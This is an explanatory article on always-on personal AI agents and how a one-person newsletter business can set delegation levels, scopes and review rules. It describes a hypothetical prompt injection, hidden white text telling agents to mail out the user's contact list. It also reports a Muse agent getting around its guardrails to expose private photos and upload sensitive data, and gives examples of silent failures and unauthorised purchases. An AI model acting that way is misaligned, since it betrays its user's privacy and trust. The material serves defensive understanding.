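# Always-on personal AI agents for research, marketing and distribution: how far to delegate

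## What an always-on personal agent is

An always-on personal agent is an AI system that keeps working between conversations, remembers earlier work, and acts through its user's accounts. Unlike a chatbot that answers only when somebody types, it can start on a schedule at seven in the morning, read the mail that came in overnight, write replies and, if its user allows it, send them.

Such an agent has five main parts. A language model chooses the next step, and tools carry it out. Account connections let the tools reach the user's mailbox, calendar or advertising account. Memory lets the agent use information from earlier work. A trigger, such as a schedule or an incoming message, starts the work without a new request.

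### Where these agents came from

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) names AutoGPT as one of the first widely discussed agents. It gave a language model tools and let it pursue a goal set by the user. Coding agents followed, including Anthropic's Claude Code, which works on files and software projects. In July 2025 OpenAI introduced a more general agent. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a system with its own computer that could analyse three competitors and build a slide deck about them once a user asked it to.

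In late November 2025, a single software engineer, Peter Steinberger, released ClawdBot, the agent that made the always-on kind popular. It drew on Claude Code, and BBC Science Focus' *Calls, bills and life admin taken care of* reports that Anthropic asked him in late January to change the name. He called it MoltBot for a few days and then OpenClaw. Users install it on their own computer or a rented server, leave the machine running day and night, and send it instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord. By May 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars (bookmarks that also signal approval) on the code-sharing site GitHub, making it the sixth most-starred project there by Pirch and colleagues' count. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* reports that Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and that OpenClaw moved to a foundation and stayed open source. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research,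 is another open-source agent of the same type.

The large companies followed within the year. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* presented shared agents for teams, which run in the cloud and keep working while the team is away. At a company event, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a progression from chat models to agents to "proactive AI" that runs constantly in the background. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase*, which reported the speech, added that many companies were still struggling with costs and that most users did not know what to ask for.

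Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, in the United States only, through its own app and WhatsApp. Meta modelled it on OpenClaw but runs each user's agent on a virtual machine, a computer emulated in the cloud, so users don't have to keep a laptop open. Muse can send email, make payments and book travel. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also describes mixed results in Meta's internal tests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower of about 2.8 million Muse downloads in the first two weeks.

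OpenAI answered on 29 September with Dots, which *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents built to handle everything". A Dot has its own cloud computer and browser. At launch it could work with more than 4,000 apps, and it ran on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model; by November it could also run on GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). At first only the more expensive plans included it. Altman told the reporter Sabrina Ortiz that the feature needs a lot of computing power and that a limited release would show how people use it (*Dots opens up*, 2026). On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus and, for the first time, to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Probably the most important change of the autumn for someone who works alone was the resulting drop in the minimum price of access, from 100 dollars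 a month to 20 (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も*, 2026).

Google's agent is Gemini Spark. MK groups it with OpenClaw and Hermes as agents that read email and shop for their users. Anthropic is mainly a supplier here, since Claude is one of the models OpenClaw users can choose. The Indian Express also lists Microsoft's Autopilot, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and an agent named Instinct.

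### The parts

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a mailbox, and it keeps nothing from one run to the next. The software around it, which engineers call the runtime, hands it text, looks in its output for requests in an agreed format, and carries those requests out. One such operation is a *tool call*: the agent asks outside software to send an email, say, or to read a file. Pirch and colleagues take their definition of an agent from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.)

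Most useful tools need access to an account. Each account connection has a *scope*, the set of operations it permits, such as reading mail but not sending it. For example, when one of OpenAI's Dots has no task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research in the user's connected apps, and in that mode its tools can only read. They cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

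A scope is the set of actions a connection permits, and people often confuse it with an instruction. An instruction in an agent's settings file, such as "Never send mail without asking me", is just more text for the model to consider, and Pirch and colleagues point out that text arriving later can override it. An agent can't send mail through a read-only connection, whatever the model has read.

*Memory* is what the agent stores and reloads in later sessions: notes, preferences and standing instructions. In OpenClaw and its relatives, it consists of ordinary text files. When first installed, one of these agents asks the user about its name, its style and how to address its owner, and saves the answers. It later adds daily notes and longer-lasting lessons. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the software condenses the material from time to time. Pirch and colleagues consider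 this step delicate because a mistake or a planted sentence can survive it and influence the agent's later work. Memory is easy to correct when it is a text file on the user's own disk, but harder to correct in a Dot. The user can ask a Dot not to use a piece of information but cannot delete a single memory. Clearing what a Dot has retained means deleting the Dot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

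The trigger can be a clock time, an outside event such as a new message, or a "heartbeat" (a regular wake-up at which the software checks for pending work). In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks*, a plugin (a connection to an outside app such as Gmail) supplies current information, a saved "skill" stores the method, and the scheduled task sets when the work happens. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* also describes tasks that start when an event occurs.

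A skill is a written description of how to reach a goal. The model reads it on every run and chooses the tool calls itself, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls on different days, depending on the model and what else it has just read. An agent can't be relied on to do exactly the same thing each time, as an ordinary mail merge does.

"Always-on" also slightly overstates how these agents run, at least for the OpenClaw family. A loop runs continuously, waiting for events, and the model runs only when one arrives. The loop needs a computer that stays awake, so many early OpenClaw users bought a separate small one for it, and Meta and OpenAI supply a machine in the cloud.

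### Three kinds of job, and one newsletter

For an agent, research means finding and monitoring information. Marketing means deciding what to say, who to say it to, and what to spend. Distribution means sending and publishing the result.

One assignment often involves research, marketing and distribution. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that finds a promising sales lead overnight, which is research, and then helps to tailor the pitch, which is marketing. It also describes Dots tracking what a salesperson promised each prospect and "drafting follow-ups". Sending a follow-up would be distribution, but OpenAI's example ends with the draft. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* suggests a use closer to publishing, in which a Dot takes an interview recording, writes social captions and show notes, and picks out possible clips.

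In an invented example, a self-employed writer with no staff publishes a weekly newsletter with 4,000 subscribers. She sets up an always-on agent to do four things.

| Work | Amount | Over a year | Kind of job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sources | 40 a day | 14,600 readings | Research |
| Draft social posts | 5 a week | 260 posts | Marketing; distribution once published |
| Send outreach emails | 50 a week | 2,600 emails | Marketing (whom to write to, and what); distribution (sending) |
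| Manage advertising | 20 dollars a day | 7,300 dollars | Marketing |

The sources are news sites, blogs and other newsletters in her field. The outreach emails go to people outside her list, such as podcast hosts and possible sponsors. The yearly column includes holidays because the agent is meant to run all the time.

The daily amounts look small, but they add up over a year. Twenty dollars a day comes to 7,300 dollars a year, which is a real expense for a one-person business. The 2,600 emails go out under the writer's name, mostly to people who have never heard of her. Research is by far the largest item by count, and only she sees it until some of it gets into a post or an email.

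### From a morning trigger to a finished draft

It is seven o'clock on a Monday, and the writer is asleep. Pirch and colleagues based their account of the cycle on OpenClaw and similar systems, and it fits her agent well enough to follow step by step.

The scheduler produces an event when it is time for the morning run. (If the event were a message from outside, a component called the gateway would first check whether the sender may talk to the agent.) The runtime then assembles the system prompt, the text that the model will see first. Pirch and colleagues write this as $p_s = f(I, M_e, T, S, C_e)$, where $I$ is the agent's identity file, $M_e$ the memories relevant to this event, $T$ the list of available tools, $S$ the descriptions of installed skills and $C_e$ the recent history of the session. For the writer, $M_e$ might hold a note that she dislikes exclamation marks and another that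 last Thursday's post was about paper prices. The event becomes a second piece of text, an instruction to read the sources and then draft today's post.

These two texts start a list, which the runtime passes to the model. The model outputs a tool call, a request to fetch the first source. The runtime fetches the page, adds it to the end of the list, and passes the whole list back to the model, which then outputs a call for the second source. This repeats until the list contains the necessary material.

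By the fortieth source, the list contains the writer's instructions and forty web pages by other people, all in one run of text. *Prompt injection* is text in a page, message or file that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. Suppose the twenty-third page includes an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for AI assistants to email their user's contact list to a certain address. The writer would never see it, but the model receives it in the same form as everything else, and its next output may be a tool call that carries it out. Pirch and colleagues found that all four popular agents they examined, including OpenClaw, put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. Whether the contact list is then sent depends on the agent's scopes. An agent that can only read and save drafts has no easy way to send it.

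None of that happens on this Monday. The model picks a story from the eleventh source, and its next tool call saves a 90-word draft post in a folder. It may also write a line to memory so that Wednesday's post doesn't repeat Monday's.

The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the run reaches a maximum number of steps set in the software. The runtime sends the user a closing message either way, so a message with a neat draft attached does not show that the agent read all forty sources. It may have reached the step limit after thirty-one. A fuller account is in the *action log*, where the agent's software records tool calls, inputs, approvals and results. How much of the log the user sees depends on the product and its settings. Dots, for instance, list each activity as in progress, scheduled or completed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on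 AI agents that are always watching*.

The draft is finished, and nobody outside has seen it. If the model's next output is a call to publish the post, the software can hold that call and show the writer a *permission prompt*, a request to allow or deny one action before it runs. Engadget relays an example from OpenAI in which one tester's Dot noticed that its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the user approved.

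Whether the prompt appears depends on the *delegation level*, meaning how much the agent may do with one kind of action. There are five levels, which the Monday post can illustrate. At "read", the agent collects the story and the writer composes the post. At "draft", it writes the ninety words and she publishes them herself. At "act after approval", it publishes when she taps yes. At "act and report", it publishes and tells her afterwards. At "act alone", it publishes without telling her. Each kind of action has its own level, so the same agent can publish posts alone and still have no right to touch the advertising budget. So far the writer has decided only that her agent "sends" fifty emails a week and "manages" twenty dollars a day, and either verb could mean that it asks her every time or never.

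## Deciding which tasks to hand over

The newsletter writer's agent has to do several different things to send fifty outreach emails a week. For each one, it reads a podcast's website, finds the host's address, writes an email, sends it, and notes in memory that the host has heard from her. She can delete a bad draft or a wrong note, but she can't take back an email once a stranger has read it.

A single delegation level for the whole job will be wrong for most of these steps. If the agent needed her approval for every reading, post and email, she would get 335 permission prompts a week, nearly all of them about web pages, but without any approvals it would send emails she hadn't seen. So she sets a level for each kind of action.

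### Five questions about each action

She lists every kind of action in the job and asks the same questions about each one:

1. Can she undo it?
2. Who else sees it?
3. Can it spend money?
4. Does it touch private data?
5. Can she check the result cheaply?

Her approval doesn't make an action any easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on what the tool does and how hard the action is to reverse in practice. She can delete a social post, but a few hundred people may have read it by then. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, counts drafting an email as reversible and sending it as irreversible, yet an agent can go from one to the other with a single tool call.

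She can judge how far a mistake would spread by the size of the audience. An outreach email reaches one podcast host, while the weekly issue reaches 4,000 subscribers. Whether an agent can spend money depends more on what it is connected to than on its task. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, notes that an agent with a computer and browser can take any action that a person could take with them. If the writer has saved her card in that browser, an agent that is only supposed to read sources can also buy things.

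Private data is a risk even when the agent only reads it, because the model can include anything it has read in a later tool call, such as the email containing her contact list described in the hidden instruction. She should therefore be stricter about letting the agent send anything when a task involves private data.

She can check a ninety-word post in half a minute. To check a summary of forty sources, she would have to open many of them, and by then she would have done much of the job herself. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition," which means delegating a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise splitting it until each piece can be verified that way. She can't precisely verify the result of "Find good podcasts for me," but she can verify "List podcasts with an episode on my subject in the past sixty days, and link to the episode" by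 clicking the links. She still decides which of those shows she would enjoy appearing on, because that is a matter of taste.

For her own list, the answers lead to these starting levels:

| Kind of action | Can she undo it? | Who else sees it? | Spends money? | Private data? | Cheap to check? | Starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a research note for her files | Yes | Nobody | No | No | Partly | Act alone |
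| Pause an advertisement | Yes | Nobody directly | No | No | Yes | Act and report |
| Publish a social post | Partly | Anyone | No | No | Yes | Act after approval |
| Send an outreach email | No | One stranger | No | No | Yes | Act after approval |
| Raise the advertising budget | Only what is still unspent | Nobody | Yes | No | Yes | Act after approval |
| Answer a subscriber's complaint | No | One subscriber | No | Yes | Yes | Draft |

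The agent can do the research note alone because a bad one would do her little harm, even though it is the hardest item in the table to check. The reply to a subscriber stays at "draft" because the agent has to read her correspondence to write it. She would also see the reply before it went out under "act after approval", but at "draft" she doesn't have to give the agent the ability to send messages.

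IMDA's guidance, which is for organisations, uses much the same factors: the scope of the agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and how much the agent decides for itself. It also distinguishes reading from writing and recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. It acknowledges that monitoring everything becomes impractical at scale.

### From operator to observer

Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are defined by the role left to the user.

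Feng and colleagues illustrate the user's roles with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An *operator* plans the work and calls on the agent for help, for instance to summarise a page. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any part. A *consultant* lets the agent lead, and the agent asks for their preferences and expertise, such as which branch of the literature to explore. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

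The delegation levels fit these roles roughly, as the outreach emails show:

| Delegation level | What the agent may do | What the writer does | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Collect facts about a podcast | Writes and sends the email | Operator |
| Draft | Write the email and save it | Edits and sends it | Collaborator |
| Act after approval | Send it once she agrees | Allows or denies it | Approver |
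| Act and report | Send it, then tell her | Reads the report | Observer |
| Act alone | Send it | Looks at the log if she wants to | Observer |

A role describes the user's place in a whole task, whereas a delegation level covers one kind of action, so the writer can be an observer of research notes and an approver of emails on the same morning. The consultant role has no row because an agent can ask the writer at any level which of two angles she prefers, and that question seeks her preference rather than her permission. Feng and colleagues' observer always has less control than the writer, who can change the agent's instructions for the next day even at "act alone".

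Their main claim is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly argues that an assessment of capability should inform how much autonomy an agent is permitted, but not settle it. The release of a better model is therefore a reason for the writer to review the levels she has set, but doesn't by itself change them.

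Judging when to ask is an open problem for agents, according to Feng and colleagues. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives a reason for caution about leaving that judgement to the agent. The agents it studied sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, but did not seem able to recognise reliably when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner.

Asking too often is also probably less harmful than asking too rarely. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identifies 23 kinds of delegation failure from a collection of 163,487 Reddit posts and reports how 73 experienced users rated them. The material comes largely from people who use coding agents. Unnecessary requests for permission averaged 1.93 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, among the lowest scores. Taking consequential action without asking was among the failures that users rated both severe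 and hard to notice. If the writer can't decide between two levels, she should start with the lower one.

### When review pays

Approval takes her time, so she needs a way to tell whether a review is worth it. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is bad, $L$ the loss if a bad action goes through, $d$ the share of bad actions that her review catches, and $r$ the cost of one review. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost of each action is $pL$. If she reviews it, she pays $r$ every time, and a bad action still gets past her with probability $p(1-d)$. Review pays when

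$$r + p(1-d)L < pL,$$

which simplifies to

$$r < pdL.$$

The right-hand side is the loss she can expect one review to prevent. Her answers about undoing, audience, money and private data help her estimate $L$, and her answer about checking helps her estimate $d$ and $r$. None of the five answers helps her estimate $p$.

Suppose she also lets the agent assemble and send the weekly issue. In this invented example, 2 percent of issues contain something bad, such as a false claim about a sponsor, and each bad issue costs her 2,000 dollars in lost sponsorship. Reviewing an issue takes her 15 minutes, which she values at 10 dollars, and catches 60 percent of the bad ones. Her expected cost per issue is 0.02 × 2,000 = 40 dollars without review and 10 + 0.02 × 0.4 × 2,000 = 26 dollars with it. Reviewing therefore saves her 14 dollars an issue, or 728 dollars over 52 issues.

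A private research note is more likely to be wrong, say 5 percent of the time, but a wrong one costs her only 5 dollars' worth of wasted effort. If the agent acts without review, mistakes cost her an average of 25 cents per note. A review costs 1 dollar, so reviewing each note would cost more than it saves, even if it caught every mistake.

The formula slightly overstates the benefit of review because it assumes that fixing a caught mistake takes no effort and that she never blocks an action that was fine.

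### Where the rule fails

The writer doesn't know $p$, and she can't learn it quickly from her own experience. With her other numbers fixed, reviewing the weekly issue is no longer worthwhile once $p$ falls below $r/(dL)$, here 10/1,200, or about one bad issue in 120. If every issue has the same independent chance of being bad, she would need about 358 clean issues in a row to be 95 percent confident that $p$ is below that threshold. That would take nearly seven years, and the model behind her agent will have changed many times by then. After one clean year, she could only rule out, with the same confidence, a $p$ above roughly 5.6 percent.

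She can't easily look the number up either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It has no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

Memory is also an unreliable guide. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a case in which an agent had failed them, only 36 of 73 described a specific delegation failure. How often participants recalled each kind of failure did not correlate with how often they recognised it when shown examples. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A tally of failures that she keeps while reviewing will be more reliable than her impression at the end of the year.

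The formula also treats $d$ as if it had nothing to do with $L$. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, the more severe users judged a kind of failure to be, the harder they expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These are perceptions, with only 14 to 17 people rating each kind, but if the pattern holds it undermines review where she most wants it. At $d$ = 0.6 and $L$ = 2,000 dollars, $dL$ is 1,200 dollars. At $d$ = 0.1 and $L$ = 10,000 dollars, it is 1,000. The loss is five times as large, and the review is worth less. (Measured values of $d$ come up with the approval rules.)

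Expected loss is a poor guide when a rare mistake could end the business. Suppose each action carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that costs her 100,000 dollars and bankrupts her. The expected loss is one dollar per action, so a two-dollar review never pays for itself, even if it catches every disaster. But her agent makes 17,460 readings, posts and emails a year, and over that many actions the chance of at least one disaster is about 16 percent. A large company that could absorb the loss might accept that risk, but a one-person business that goes bankrupt has no later years over which to average the loss.

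Withholding the permission that the disaster depends on would be better than reviewing all those actions, because it makes the disaster impossible or at least much smaller. An agent with access to her bank account could empty it, but one that can only spend a prepaid 20 dollars a day could not.

Errors that repeat across many actions, however, make checking more worthwhile. Suppose a bad outreach email costs her 10 dollars, a check costs 50 cents, and $p$ and $d$ are still 2 percent and 0.6. If each email goes wrong independently, $pdL$ is 12 cents, so checking each one wastes money. But if the agent has saved a wrong sponsorship price in memory, all fifty emails that week will contain it. The average is still one bad email a week, but it now comes from a 2 percent chance of fifty bad ones. A single 50-cent check before the batch goes out guards against a loss of 500 dollars, which raises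 $pdL$ to 6 dollars. Reading one email carefully is then worth twelve times what it costs, although reading all fifty might not be worth it.

### How much autonomy to allow at all

So far the writer has taken the agent as given and set limits for each kind of action. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building any agent that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance.

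Mitchell and colleagues, all at the AI company Hugging Face, examined how handing over more control to agents affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, such as the amount of help an agent can give, but so do risks to safety, privacy and security. Errors also compound because an agent, unlike a chatbot, can act on a false output by making the wrong tool call and then build further steps on that call. An agent free to write any code might also get around the restrictions people had put on it. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

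Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help researchers understand human intelligence, or that artificial general intelligence would need it and could bring large economic gains and help with problems such as hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system. Their paper reviews literature and product claims and does not measure how often agents cause harm. It makes a good case that risk rises as people give up more control, but a weaker case that no use could ever justify full autonomy. Feng and colleagues, for instance, think it may be justified inside a closed test environment, or where human intervention would demonstrably make the result worse.

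The two papers also define "fully autonomous" differently. Mitchell and colleagues base it on what code the system can create and run, and Feng and colleagues on whether the user can intervene. An agent that writes unrestricted programs but waits for approval before running each one would be fully autonomous only by Mitchell and colleagues' definition. The agent that saves the writer's research notes would be fully autonomous only by Feng and colleagues' definition, because nobody approves the notes, but it can only save text in one folder, which is far from what Mitchell and colleagues want to prevent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, but whether that is right depends on the definition.

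Anthropic thinks people are more likely to delegate too little. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The main evidence comes from its coding agent, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1 percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If better models were the only cause, these stretches should have jumped in length at each release, but they grew smoothly. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest coding tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

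Mittal and colleagues' survey offers some support. People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to delegate again. This could mean that newcomers are too cautious or that experienced users have become used to things that ought to bother them, and the ratings are consistent with both.

Anthropic sells these models and used Claude to classify the data, but the bigger problem for the writer is that most of this evidence comes from programming, where people can test the result and usually restore the previous version. In a wider sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, about half in software engineering, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and emails make up about 15 percent of the writer's 17,460 yearly readings,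 posts and emails.

Experienced Claude Code users also kept supervising the agent, though they partly replaced approving its actions with watching it work. They let it run without any approvals in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for newer users, but they interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent. The writer can't watch her agent at seven in the morning while she is asleep. It seems plausible that the agent could handle more autonomy than she gives it with her research notes, but Anthropic's figures give her little reason to let it send mail without her approval.

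Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned with how the handover happens. They want delegation to include an explicit transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and limits, because otherwise nobody can say who is at fault when something goes wrong. That makes sense between two people, because an employee who accepts a task can also answer for it, but it is hard to see how a software agent could. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership from delegation, which suits the writer better. *Ownership* ties the agent to the person responsible for it, while *delegation* gives the agent a time-limited right to act, which the owner can revoke early. The writer gives the agent authority but remains responsible for what it does, so a podcast host insulted by one of its emails will complain to her.

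Much of Tomašev and colleagues' framework, including markets in which agents bid for tasks, is a proposal for a far larger system than hers. They also acknowledge that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks fall below a "complexity floor" and aren't worth the overhead of formal delegation. She can skip formal delegation for the research notes. For the outreach emails, a few lines are enough: until 31 March, the agent may send up to fifty emails a week to podcast hosts and possible sponsors, each after her approval, and it may not quote a price. When that permission expires, she has to use her tally to decide again whether to widen it. She also has to set the approval requirement and the weekly limit in the software, not just in the agent's instructions.

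## Choosing between capability and predictability

The writer's limits would suit almost any agent, but how often they block an action depends on which agent she picks. Launch announcements mostly describe *capability*, which is how hard a task an agent can do at all. She also needs to know how often the agent succeeds, whether it does the same thing each time, and whether it stays within the task she gave it.

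Suppose an agent's task is to find podcast hosts' email addresses. A capable agent can find an address that appears only in an old press release. Its success rate might be nine addresses in ten. It is consistent if it misses the same show every week rather than a different one each time. If it pays for a host's private newsletter because the address is printed at the bottom, that is *overreach*, an action the user's task didn't authorize, even if it seems helpful.

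An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. A simple script that checks only each show's contact page will miss many addresses, but it will find the same ones every week and never buy anything.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a job has 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and a single failed step ruins the job. The chance that all 50 succeed is

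$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605,$$

or about 60 percent.

An outreach email takes only five steps, from reading the podcast's site to noting the contact in memory. The agent must get each step right 99.6 percent of the time just to keep bad emails to the 2 percent assumed in the earlier example. If the errors are independent, all fifty emails will be good in only about 36 percent of weeks.

The arithmetic underestimates the success rate when the software can detect a failed step and repeat it. One retry cuts the failure rate per step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the 50-step job then succeeds 99.5 percent of the time. Retrying works if a page failed to load by chance, but not if the page is behind a paywall, because the second attempt fails for the same reason, or if the agent misread a price, because the software detects no error. The forty sources in the morning reading don't depend on one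 another, so if one fails, the writer still gets notes on the other thirty-nine.

Repeating a whole task has the same effect as adding steps. An agent that succeeds in 90 percent of runs succeeds in all of eight runs only $0.9^8$, or about 43 percent, of the time. Researchers call this measure pass^k: the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of $k$ runs of a task, averaged over all the tasks in a test. If there are $T$ tasks and the agent's chance of success on task $t$ is $p_t$, then

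$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}.$$

The similar-looking pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of the $k$ runs succeeds. For the agent with a 90 percent success rate, pass@8 is 99.999999 percent.

When the agent suggests podcasts, pass@k is close to the right measure for the writer, because a bad list wastes a minute of her time and a second search may turn up something better. She needs a high pass^k when it sends emails, because every bad email goes to a stranger.

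She can't work out pass^k from an average success rate. An agent with a 90 percent chance of completing each of ten tasks has a pass^8 of 43 percent. One that always completes nine of them and never the tenth has the same average but a pass^8 of 90 percent, and it is much easier to work with because she can do the tenth task herself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If that is the share of tasks completed, its pass^5 could be anywhere from 20 percent, if it is equally likely to complete every task, to 72.6 percent, if it completes the same tasks every time.

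### What repeated tests have found

The best-known measure of AI agents' capability depends on the success rate required. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares agents with human experts on more than a hundred software tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the time an expert needs for a task to the agent's chance of completing it. The agent's 50 percent *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in expert time, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing, and the 80 percent horizon is defined in the same way. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 50 percent horizon is at least 16 hours, while the 80 percent horizon is about 3 hours, at most a fifth as long.

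Even an 80 percent success rate would be poor for emails sent in the writer's name. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method. A rough estimate comes from drawing the same type of curve (logistic in the logarithm of task length) through the 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and the 80 percent horizon of 3 hours, then extending it. This gives a little over an hour at 90 percent and about four minutes at 99 percent. The exact values mean little, but they show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

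This evidence comes from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, mostly from tidy tasks that a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and expects horizons in other fields to vary greatly. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

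Long time horizons also matter less to the writer than they might seem. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, her outreach is a short task done fifty times a week. Most current models can write one good email, but she needs a model that does it all fifty times.

METR's results also show that an agent's failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, the agent would have succeeded on all six runs for fewer than 2 percent of the tasks.

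*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on work closer to the writer's. The Princeton group ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task they used from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and changed bookings, and the group used only the 26 tasks that other researchers had verified. They also reworded the instructions, rearranged the data that tools returned, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent.

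Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs end the same way and 0 if half succeed, so an agent that always fails also scores 1. Models that could solve a task often didn't solve it every time. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when somebody reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

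After each task, the group also asked the model how confident it was. In recent models, average confidence has come closer to the average success rate. But on GAIA, confidence has become no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and in some of the newest models it has become worse. The writer therefore shouldn't use the agent's stated confidence to decide which emails to check.

The study used one software setup for each benchmark, and another setup might give different scores, but its general advice still fits her case. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable to leave on its own. In her terms, it could be good enough for "draft" but not for "act alone".

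### Muse in Meta's internal tests

Meta's employees ran into much the same problem with Muse. A Reuters report in Arab News describes their internal posts from around the time of the launch. One employee found Muse so useful for arranging travel that they called it "the third participant" on their three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Another asked it to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without telling the user, and sometimes turned the monitoring off "for no apparent reason". Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, kept having to log back in, sometimes several times within a few minutes.

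An agent also overreached when a user asked about the toys visible in pictures from a child's birthday party. It got around its guardrails and exposed the user's private iCloud photos. An earlier version of the report, in The Straits Times, also mentions uploads of sensitive information without permission.

These are a handful of anecdotes, and nobody has published how often such incidents happened. Meta had already delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and it didn't comment on the incidents.

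Refreshing a web page is far easier than planning three weeks in Indonesia. But a traveller can correct an itinerary when reading it, while a monitor is useful only if it keeps running when nobody is looking. Its failures are also hard to notice, because a monitor that has stopped produces nothing, just like one that has found no tickets. The writer has the same problem with her forty sources, since a broken reader looks the same to her as a quiet morning. She can tell the difference if the scheduling software, not the model, sends her a daily count of the pages opened.

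### Are stronger agents less predictable?

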